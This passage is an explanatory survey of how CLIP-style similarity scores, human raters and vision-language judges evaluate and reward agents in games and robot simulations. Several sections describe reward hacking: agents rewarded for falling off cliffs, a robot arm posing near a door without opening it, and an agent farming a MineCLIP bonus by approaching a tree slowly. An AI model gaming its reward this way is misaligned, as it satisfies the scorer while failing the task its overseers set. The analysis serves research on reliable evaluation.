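An added phrase hurt in the tangram test but evidently helped with pixel game maps. Merino and colleagues found that CLIP did poorly with the bare captions, so they put "a frame from a pixel game map of" in front of each one. Because the effect can vary with the kind of picture, an evaluator has to test the wording on the pictures in question.

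*DreamCraft* (2024), which generates Minecraft buildings and other objects from written descriptions, also uses CLIP to compare the structures with the text. Resemblance is a reasonable aim for something that people will mostly look at, but it doesn't establish that a house has an entrance.

### Subject and quality in paintings

If two attempts at "build a beautiful house" both show a house, the verdict depends on how well the agent built each one. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) studied a similar difference in paintings.

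The researchers began with 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The version of CLIP that was best at recognising styles ranked the right style first for 45.7% of the paintings. Many of its mistakes involved related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. The same version ranked the right summary first 81.4% of the time, although there were far more summaries than styles to choose from. The researchers conclude that the embeddings represent a painting's subject more strongly than its style.

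The next test used 953 pictures that 12 image generators had produced from 73 prompts. CLIP matched 87% to 90% of the pictures to the right prompt, depending on the version. People had rated how well each picture followed its prompt, as good, neutral or bad, while comparing it with other pictures from the same prompt. CLIP's scores correlated with the average human ratings at only 0.38 to 0.44, while different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.7.

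These results are consistent because the 73 prompts describe very different scenes, so the subject alone usually identifies the right prompt. Pictures from the same prompt usually share a subject and differ in details, style and workmanship. An evaluator comparing several attempts at one instruction has to judge these differences.

Given a prompt for two knights fighting on horseback, an image generator drew only one. People marked the picture down, but CLIP's score didn't reflect the missing opponent. Visible defects, such as extra fingers, also had little effect on the score. Asperti and colleagues tried to predict people's defect ratings from the embeddings with a linear formula, but it explained almost none of the variation. Combining the human defect ratings with CLIP's score raised the best version's correlation with people's verdicts from 0.437 to 0.497, which shows that the defects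 had influenced those verdicts in a way the score missed.

*4-Doodle* (2025) gives an example in which a half-drawn fish scored higher than a better drawing. If the visible half is enough to identify a fish, finishing the drawing may add little to the similarity.

### How to read a correlation of 0.4

Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If $x_i$ is the CLIP score of attempt $i$, $y_i$ is its human rating, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

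$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. A correlation of 0.4 doesn't mean that CLIP is right 40% of the time.

A more intuitive measure is how often the score picks the better of two random attempts. If the scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution (each forms a bell curve, and together they form an oval cloud of points), the probability is

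$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.4 therefore gives 13 more correct choices per 100 pairs than tossing a coin, and a correlation of 0.7 gives 25 more. These figures are only approximate for the paintings, because ratings on a three-point scale don't follow a bell curve exactly.

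In the same model, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If an evaluator chooses the attempt with the highest score, its quality is on average only $r$ times as far above the mean, or 0.62 standard deviations if $r$ is 0.4.

The gap between CLIP and people in the painting study may be wider than the difference between 0.4 and 0.7. CLIP's 0.4 is its correlation with the average of several people's ratings, and averaging removes some of their individual quirks. The 0.7 for people is the correlation between their separate ratings, which still contain those quirks. CLIP's correlation with one person's ratings would probably be lower than 0.4.

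Spearman's correlation, which Jiang and Lu used for distance, depends only on the order of the numbers, so it can be 1 even if the points follow a curve. CLIP did much better in a 2024 evaluation on satellite images, with a Pearson correlation of 0.61 and a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The gap suggests that the score put the items in nearly the right order, but that equal steps in score didn't mean equal steps in rating. So CLIP's correlation can differ from about 0.4 depending on the pictures, what people are judging, and whether each point stands for one picture or an average of many.

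### Why averages can agree when single verdicts don't

Suppose a score equals the true quality of a single attempt plus random error, and its correlation with that quality is 0.4. If the variance of quality is 1, the variance of the error must be 5.25, since 1/√(1 + 5.25) = 0.4. Suppose also that a fifth of the variance in quality comes from differences between agents, and the rest from differences between attempts by the same agent.

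If an evaluator averages 100 attempts per agent, the variance of the error falls to 0.0525. The variance of the agents' average quality is 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208. The correlation between average score and average quality is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.208}{0.208+0.0525}} \approx 0.89$$

The score hasn't improved, and it is still higher for the better of two attempts only 63% of the time. It may be good enough to compare two agents over many attempts, but it doesn't reliably show which of those attempts succeeded. A reward based on the score has the same limitation, because a learning agent receives it for each attempt separately.

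The calculation also assumes the errors are independent. If an agent habitually stands close to walls, and this raises its score every time, averaging does not remove the error.

Tang and colleagues provide a real example. Alongside CLIP, they used a checklist that breaks each request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a sofa and whether the lamp is to the left of the bed. The table gives the results of six systems on 56 requests to place a single piece of furniture. (The CLIP scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.)

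| System | Requirements met | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| HoloDeck | 48% | 24.90 |
| SceneTeller | 62% | 23.98 |
| Respace | 63% | 24.42 |
| DirectLayout | 92% | 26.23 |
| SG-Agent | 97% | 28.42 |
| SG-Mini | 99% | 24.46 |

SG-Mini met nearly every requirement, yet its CLIP score was lower than that of HoloDeck, which met fewer than half. Many of the requests specify a position and a direction, such as an armchair in the centre of the room facing west. A picture can match "armchair" well even if the chair faces east.

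The correlation between the two columns is 0.56. It is 0.87 for rooms with several objects and 0.95 for objects placed on other objects. CLIP scores therefore ranked the systems fairly well on the more complicated requests, perhaps because the weaker systems left out whole objects. However, six systems are very few for a correlation, and missing pictures may have raised it, because Tang and colleagues recorded a CLIP score of 0 when a system failed to produce a room. The test with objects placed on other objects had only 17 scenes, so a single missing room would lower a system's average by about 1.5 points.

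Tang and colleagues also asked nine professionals to rate the rooms' looks from 0 to 100. For rooms with several objects, HoloDeck received 75.9 and SG-Mini 60.3, while CLIP gave SG-Mini the higher score, 27.87 against 25.16. SG-Mini had met slightly more of the requirements, 62% against 55%. The team observes that people tended to favour clean, uncrowded rooms even when requested objects were missing. Someone who asks for a beautiful house with a library, a kitchen and a tower would face the same conflict. They would have to decide how much beauty makes up for a missing tower before any score could be right or wrong.

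## What happens when an agent is trained to raise the score?

Training an agent on a score is a harder test of the score than checking it against recorded attempts. The agent learns to repeat whatever scores highest, including any failures it finds that score as high as a success, even if the recordings contained no such failures.

Suppose a random attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in such a failure. A test set of 200 random attempts then has only about a 2% chance of containing one. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid for 10 million steps, or 100,000 attempts of 100 steps each. Over that many attempts, even an agent acting at random would produce the failure about ten times. A learning agent gets a reward each time, so it produces the failure more and more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent's reward goes up without the agent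 getting better at the task.

### Minecraft agents trained on CLIP and MineCLIP

Fan and colleagues compared several rewards on eight programmatic and four creative tasks. The hand-written rewards used the game state to score the agent's progress, and the "success only" reward was given only when the agent completed the task. Agents trained with MineCLIP also received this success reward on the programmatic tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

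| Task | MineCLIP (transformer) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Hand-written | Success only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
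| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | – | – | 26.3 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 54.3 | – | – | 9.9 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 88.1 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 | 98.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

Agents trained with the original CLIP failed every attempt at the eight programmatic tasks and at digging a hole, even though CLIP had classified recorded attempts at digging fairly well, with an F1 score of 80.6. For finding the ocean, its F1 score was 98.4, but agents trained on it succeeded in only 9.9% of attempts. Success on the creative tasks was measured with MineCLIP, which introduces circularity. A score can distinguish finished holes from ordinary failures and still give no useful guidance to an agent that has never dug one, or reward it for something else.

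The spider result suggests that CLIP's reward can make an agent perform worse. Agents trained with only the success reward won 47.8% of their fights, although this varied widely between runs, while agents trained with the CLIP reward won none. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's signals were worse than no extra reward because Minecraft's creatures look too unlike real ones.

MineCLIP did much better. Its transformer version averaged 37% success over the eight programmatic tasks, compared with 45% for the hand-written rewards and 7% for the success reward alone. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards comparable because a paired t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But with only eight tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for MineCLIP's average success runs from about 27 points lower than the hand-written rewards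 to about 12 points higher.

MineCLIP's reward also worked better for an agent that already had related skills. Fan and colleagues took an agent trained on all 12 tasks and gave it a new one, "hunt a pig". It succeeded in 1.3% of attempts at first and in 46.0% after further training with MineCLIP. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of new experience never succeeded.

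In 2026, Chen and colleagues retested four of these tasks and got less favourable results. They trained their agents without self-imitation learning, which Fan and colleagues had used.

| Task | Hand-written | Success only | Original CLIP | MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 84% | 59% | 11% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 37% | 37% | 31% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 47% | 40% | 20% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 15% | 2% | 9% |

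MineCLIP did worse than the success reward alone on all four tasks, and worse than the original CLIP on three. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, five from each of three runs, so the small gaps could be due to chance, but the gap for the spider is too large to dismiss. MineCLIP's good results in the first study may therefore have depended on self-imitation.

### Rewards for falling off cliffs

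In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Pixl2R and ELLM-, the two similarity-based reward models that gave high scores to reversed clips and negated instructions. They used the same three games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, Minigrid and Crafter, and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, for every agent. For comparison, they trained an agent with DEIR, which rewards seeing something new, regardless of the instructions.

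They graded the agents from the games' own records. If $s_k$ is the agent's success rate on subtask $k$ and there are $N$ subtasks, the grade is

$$\sqrt[N]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_N)}-1$$

This formula favours similar success rates across subtasks. An agent that always completes one of two subtasks and never the other scores 0.41, while one that completes each half the time scores 0.50.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from novelty |
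|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |

The agents with similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% below the novelty agent. In all three games, they also scored below the agent with no extra reward, although the difference was tiny in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Adding a similarity reward to the novelty reward made the agent much worse in Minigrid and Crafter.

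Maps of where the agents earned their rewards help to explain this. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to fetch a key and leave through a door, but it also earned rewards over large areas where it had achieved nothing, and was rewarded for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues found that agents tended to repeat easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder ones that needed good timing.

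Part of the shortfall in Crafter came from the instructions rather than the similarity score. The researchers gave the agent a fixed list of instructions that led to a diamond, but the list didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. They acknowledge that following the list hindered the agent, whichever reward model they used.

### Why a false reward does more harm than a missing one

A reward model can reward a failure, which is a false positive, or give no reward for a success, which is a false negative. To find out which error is worse, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models from the game state of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so that they could control the errors exactly.

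In one test, the false-negative model rewarded only genuine subgoals and left out a certain percentage of them. The false-positive model rewarded every genuine subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The agents' final scores fell further with the false-positive model.

A second test covered three rooms and used another novelty reward, RND. The learning measure in the table is the area under the total-reward curve, which is larger when the agent earns more reward earlier in training.

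| Extra reward | Learning measure | Attempts that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect subgoal rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect subgoal rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and small rewards near each subgoal | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and subgoal rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The agent trained with only the novelty reward received no reward for following instructions, as if the model had missed every success. It still reached the exit every time. Perfect subgoal rewards improved the agent's learning only slightly, by less than the margin of error, while false rewards harmed it badly.

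The worst model rewarded subgoals in any order. An agent could still get the highest reward by completing all of them, but in practice it kept returning to the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without having fetched the key. Similarity scores have the same insensitivity to order on recorded clips, and here it was enough to stop most agents from finishing.

Discounting is one reason false rewards are attractive. Reinforcement-learning agents usually value a reward less the further in the future it is. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per step in Crafter and Minigrid, so a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. An immediate false reward of 0.1 is worth more, even if the agent can collect it only once. If the agent can collect it at every step, it is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.

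The researchers also give a theoretical argument. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that the best possible agent could still earn from state $s$, and let $h(s)$ be an estimate of it based on the reward model. A false positive makes $h$ too high, because the agent appears to be closer to its goal than it is. A bound from earlier work limits the part of the agent's shortfall that comes from errors in $h$:

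$$\text{Bias}\le(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, $\beta$ sets the weight of the estimate, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value once the estimate is part of the reward. Underestimates increase the first sum, which is an average over the states the best agent visits, and those states don't change during training. Overestimates increase the second sum, which is an average over the states the learning agent visits. Training leads the agent to visit overrated states more often, so this sum can keep growing.

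The argument compares upper limits on the damage, so it doesn't prove that every false positive does more harm than every false negative. Huang and colleagues also note that genuine rewards were very rare in their tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In easier tasks, rewarding a partly correct attempt may help the agent explore.

### BiMI: one payment, and less for common signals

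Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false positives, at the price of missing more successes. For an instruction $l$ and the agent's recent trajectory $\tau$, it is

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}(\tau,l)=\max\left(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\ 0\right)$$

The term $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of a set of correctly matched clips and instructions reached it. The agent gets the reward once, then moves on to the next instruction, so it can't build up a total from many mediocre scores.

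The other term, $p(l)$, is the share of steps at which the score passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed at 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98. If it passed at 60%, the model is probably reacting to something other than climbing, and the reward drops to 0.40.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, one payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
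| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, one payment only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI improved the Pixl2R agent by 67% and the ELLM- agent by 22%, averaged over the three games. It helped most in Minigrid, where it tripled the Pixl2R agent's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it helped little by itself but a great deal when combined with novelty. The agent there now rarely earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

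In Crafter, both agents did worse with the full BiMI formula than with the original rewards. An agent there has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, but BiMI lowers the reward for any signal that appears often, including the signals for these necessary actions.

Novelty alone is the more demanding baseline. BiMI combined with novelty clearly beat novelty alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, roughly equalled it in Minigrid and fell far short of it in Crafter. So reducing false positives removed much of the harm, but the instructions added a clear benefit in only one of the three games.

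### A simulated humanoid that learned to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues got much better results with CLIP. They trained a simulated humanoid using the similarity score as its only reward. They described each pose in one sentence and used the first wording they tried.

One team member watched 100 attempts per task and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the attempt's 100 steps.

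| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

These figures come from the best of four training runs for each task, and the team picked the saved version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward. That choice would have favoured an agent that had learned to raise the reward without doing the task. Five agents still succeeded every time, so for these poses a high score did indicate that the robot had done the task.

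Rocamonde and colleagues think CLIP couldn't distinguish standing with crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round.

The formula for their adjusted reward, which uses the baseline sentence "a humanoid robot", is easier to interpret if the difference between the image embedding and the goal embedding is split into two parts. Let $p$ be the length of the part along the line from the baseline to the goal, and $q$ the length of the part at right angles to it. The reward is then

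$$R = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^2+(1-\alpha)^2q^2\right)$$

Only $p$ measures how far the image is from the goal along the direction that separates "kneeling" from "not kneeling". At $\alpha = 0$ both parts count in full. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the squared irrelevant part counts a quarter as much, and at $\alpha = 1$ it doesn't count at all.

The adjustment brought the scores closer to human labels for kneeling, especially with small CLIP models. The agents trained on the three unsuccessful poses still failed, and values of $\alpha$ above 0.2 made them worse. All results in the table use $\alpha = 0$.

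Appearance made a larger difference. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and also fixing the camera raised it to 100%. Appearance had the same effect in a simpler task, where a car has to reach the top of a hill. The agent never learned the task with the usual bare line drawing, but with realistic textures on the hill and car, it succeeded every time for most values of $\alpha$.

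Model size mattered just as much. Three CLIP models of increasing size all produced agents that never knelt, while the largest public one produced an agent that always did. To see whether the scores themselves had improved as suddenly, the team labelled images as kneeling or not and computed

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between CLIP's score and the label. $D$ is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. It fell smoothly as the models grew. A gradual improvement in a score can therefore take an agent from complete failure to complete success, and a test on labelled images may not show in advance where the change will come.

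### True reward that rose with the learned reward

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also trained agents without any reward from the environment. Some tasks took place in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find an object, lift it or put it near another one. In the others, the agent opened apps on an Android phone.

They converted CLIP's similarities into a probability that the image matched the true goal rather than other goals from the same set of tasks. The agent received a reward of 1 if this probability exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The attempt ended as soon as the agent received a 1, so it could not earn more by continuing to stare at an object.

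The true reward, which the agent never received, rose along with the CLIP reward. A gap remained between them because CLIP sometimes rewarded failures, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. They defined reward hacking as the true reward falling while the learned reward keeps rising, which is narrower than some definitions. A longer training run might have given a different result.

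They also found that as the CLIP models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the models scored recorded attempts more accurately, and agents trained on those scores earned more true reward. In this case, the offline test predicted which reward would work better.

Agents also did better when the goal was worded as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" rather than "Open [app]". This fits CLIP's training on captions, which describe images rather than give orders.

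### Why the studies reach different results

In the successful studies, you can nearly always tell from the screen whether the agent has done the task, such as making a robot kneel or opening the calculator on a phone. But an agent that has to hunt a cow or fetch a key can produce a promising image long before it succeeds.

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to open a door, using only the similarity between the camera image and the instruction as the reward. The arm moved to where its gripper would be after opening the door, but it never touched the handle. Agents trained on similarity alone never succeeded at any of ten such tasks, including closing a drawer, which agents with an ordinary success reward always learned.

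Task length probably matters too. A pose needs one sentence and 100 steps, while Huang and colleagues gave their agent 97 instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge*. If a reward model had a 95% chance of handling each instruction correctly, and its errors were independent, it would handle all 97 correctly only 0.7% of the time.

The studies also differ in how they reward the agent. Baumli and colleagues rewarded it once, when the similarity passed a threshold. Pixl2R and ELLM- add up the similarity, which means many small false rewards could count as a completed instruction. BiMI's gains in Minigrid came largely from changing this rule.

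The evidence is better for realism and model size than for task length, because Rocamonde and colleagues varied each of the first two while keeping the task the same, and nobody in these studies did so for task length. Baumli and colleagues' homes and phone screens also look more like CLIP's training images than *Montezuma's Revenge* or Minigrid does. Huang and colleagues had trained CLIP further on their games, but this didn't prevent the false rewards.

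More recent results are just as mixed. Chen and colleagues used the original CLIP to reward agents on six control tasks outside Minecraft. The agents always succeeded at balancing a pole, straightening a rope and playing soccer with a robot arm. They swept an object into place in 67% of attempts, opened a drawer in 33% and never succeeded at carrying a glass of water.

CLIP's accuracy on pairs of images did not predict these results well. It scored the better image higher in 56% of the soccer pairs, barely above chance, yet the agent learned the task. For the drawer, it did so in only 7% of pairs, and some attempts still succeeded. Baumli and colleagues, by contrast, found that better offline accuracy meant better agents. Perhaps the agent needs good guidance at only a few critical moments, which a random set of pairs may not contain.

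*Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that CLIP recognised progress in simulated tasks better than a method that first captions each image, although CLIP's signal was noisier when the objects were small or partly hidden. CLIP was also about 400 times faster, taking 5 milliseconds per frame instead of 2 seconds. Scoring 10 million frames one after another would take 14 hours with CLIP and more than seven months with the captioning method. Speed is a serious argument for similarity rewards, because a slower method can score only a small sample of the frames.

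*MARVL* (2026) discusses CLIP scores that don't match progress on robot-arm tasks. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clear case of reward hacking in a robot nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. The reward came from a pretrained vision-language model, a broader category than CLIP, so the problem may not be specific to cosine similarity.

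### Correcting the reward during training

Fu and colleagues' method, FuRL, corrects the similarity score while the agent learns. They leave the pretrained model unchanged and add a small network after each encoder. After the agent first succeeds, they train these networks to score images from successful attempts higher than images from failures. They also train them to score later images in a successful attempt higher than earlier ones.

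This can't begin until there is a success to learn from, and an agent that follows a misleading score may never succeed. So a second agent, trained only on the success reward, takes turns with the first in controlling the robot. It can move the arm away from a position where the first agent would get stuck.

Training with the success reward alone gave an average success rate of 37% on the ten tasks. Adding the uncorrected CLIP score to that reward raised the rate only to 38%, while correcting the score with FuRL raised it to 70%. No version solved the two tasks in which the robot has to grasp an object and then move it. FuRL also depends on the environment to report success, so it can't be applied directly to an instruction like "build a beautiful house".

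DECKARD, a Minecraft agent that learns to collect and craft items, uses a simpler correction. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, pay it for a MineCLIP score only when the score reaches a new maximum for the attempt. If $\bar c$ is the average score over the last 50 steps, the payment is

$$r = 0.005\times\max(0,\ \bar c-21)$$

The agent also gets a reward of 1 when the item enters its inventory, which is 50 times the 0.02 it gets for an average score of 25. An agent that stares at a tree soon stops setting new maximum scores and gets no further reward.

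An agent can still exploit the rule, because each new maximum earns the full reward, not just a reward for the increase. If the average rises from 22 to 25, the agent earns 0.045 in total when the rise takes three equal steps, but about 0.38 when it takes 30. An agent that approaches a tree very slowly could collect more than eight times as much reward as one that walks straight up to it. Rewarding only the increase would remove this incentive, since both agents would earn 0.015.

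## What do evaluators use instead, and does it do better?

Instead of a similarity score, evaluators can read the result from the game, ask people to watch the attempt, or use a vision-language judge, a generative model like GPT-4o that answers questions about images in words. Reading the result from the game gives the most repeatable verdicts, but it works for few abstract instructions. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow. The better vision-language judges come much closer to human judgments than MineCLIP does, but they still pass some failed attempts.

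### Reading the result from the game

In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 34 browser games and wrote 170 tasks for them. They added code to each game to pass facts to the evaluator, such as the score, the player's coordinates or the number of coins. They chose these facts by hand, 233 in total, or about seven per game.

Every task has a number to reach. If $b$ is the value at the start, $\tau$ the target and $q_{\max}$ the highest value the agent reached, its progress is

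$$\text{progress} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{q_{\max}-b}{\tau-b}\right)\right)$$

An agent that has to collect ten blocks but collects only nine scores 0.9 for progress and fails the task. Similarly, in a Minecraft clone, an agent kept mining the right material but ran out of steps at 90% of its target. A similarity score probably wouldn't distinguish nearly finishing the task from finishing it.

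Progress and success can differ a great deal. The best agent made 41.9% progress on average but reached the target in only 21.2% of tasks. A student who had never seen the games made 64.1% progress and reached the target in 55.3% of tasks.

The results are also stable. Ouyang and colleagues ran the benchmark ten times with each of four agents, and the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. That variation comes from the agents and the games, since the check always gives the same result for the same game state. But a repeatable check can still measure the wrong thing. A program could count the doors and windows of a house correctly every time, but the count wouldn't show whether anyone finds the house beautiful.

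This method also requires access to the game's internal data, which commercial games seldom provide. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the team handled this problem with an agent that Google DeepMind built to play many 3D games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. In research environments, including MineDojo, the team read the game state. For commercial games, they wrote programs that use optical character recognition to look for particular words on the screen. Some programs also check pixel colours or the agent's key presses.

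Like CLIP, these programs depend on the image, but they look for messages the game displays when something has happened. A message that the player has picked up wood is much better evidence than a view of a tree.

Text can also appear by accident, for example when an agent flicking through menus briefly opens the right one. In many tasks, the SIMA Team therefore required the text to stay on screen for several seconds. In some, they also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing, to test whether it had recognised that it was done. The team's earlier agent, SIMA 1, had lower success rates on the revised tests than on the originals.

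### Asking people which attempt is better

The SIMA Team used human raters for tasks that they couldn't easily check with a program. Raters sometimes disagree, so five people rated each video independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if the raters share a misunderstanding, for example about what counts as finishing the task.

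The BASALT contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, relied on human judgement because its organisers deliberately chose vague tasks. In one, the agent starts in the mountains and must build a beautiful waterfall, then photograph it from a good spot. In another, it must build a house that suits a village's style.

Judges watched two attempts at the same task and chose the better one, which is easier than scoring each one. Two people may disagree about whether a waterfall deserves six points or eight and still agree that it is better than another.

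The organisers converted these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to rank players of online games. TrueSkill represents each agent's skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where a large $\sigma$ means that the rating is still uncertain. It also assumes that an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, with standard deviation $\beta$. The probability that agent A beats agent B is then

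$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi(t),\qquad t=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If the judge prefers A, the means change as follows:

$$\mu_A \leftarrow \mu_A+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v(t),\qquad \mu_B \leftarrow \mu_B-\frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v(t),\qquad v(t)=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

Here $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at $t$. (The formulas are slightly different when the judge calls a tie.)

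With the usual settings, a new agent starts at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. When two new agents meet, $t$ is 0 and $v$ is about 0.80, so the winner rises to 29.2 and the loser falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations shrink to 7.2 because the comparison provides some information. A surprising result changes the ratings much more than an expected one. A win for A gives $v = 0.06$ if A was the clear favourite ($t = 2$), but $v = 2.37$ if A was the clear underdog ($t = -2$).

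TrueSkill can rank agents that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. But the ratings are relative, so one agent can come first even if every agent fails to make a waterfall. To find out whether the best agent succeeded, an evaluator has to include human players for comparison or ask the judges separately.

### What a judge can do with a question

A similarity score combines everything about an attempt into one number, whereas an evaluator can ask a vision-language judge separate questions. For "build a beautiful house", the evaluator might ask whether the house has an entrance, whether the roof is complete and whether the design is attractive. A house with no entrance then fails the first question, even if its windows look convincing.

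The evaluator can also show the judge the first and last frames and ask what changed. This could catch an agent that walked up to an existing house instead of building one. If the instruction was to leave the neighbours' sheep alone, the evaluator can ask whether the agent hit one at any point, since one clear violation is enough to fail the agent.

A judge can also give a reason that a person can check, such as the roof being missing in the last frame, whereas CLIP gives only a cosine similarity, such as 0.27.

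In *MCU*, Zheng and colleagues compared MineCLIP with a GPT-4o judge that has several of these advantages. For each task, GPT-4o first writes criteria under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives the criteria and one in every 30 frames of the video. Under each heading, it must cite evidence from the frames before giving one of five grades, from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged less well without task-specific criteria.

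At 20 frames a second, the judge sees one image every 1.5 seconds. Even when asked the right question, it can miss a quick blow that falls between two images, unless the effects remain visible.

### The judge and the similarity score on the same attempts

The *MCU* comparison tests most directly whether such a judge does better than a similarity score, because both methods had to pick the better attempt in each of the same 236 pairs. Zheng and colleagues also tested their method with two open models, MiniCPM and JarvisVLA, in place of GPT-4o. The table gives the F1 scores.

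| Kind of task | MineCLIP | MiniCPM | JarvisVLA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11 | 65 | 73 | 100 |
| Building | 45 | 43 | 62 | 85 |
| Crafting | 44 | 80 | 73 | 62 |
| Mining | 73 | 59 | 84 | 73 |
| Exploration | 0 | 53 | 65 | 100 |
| Average | 34.6 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 |

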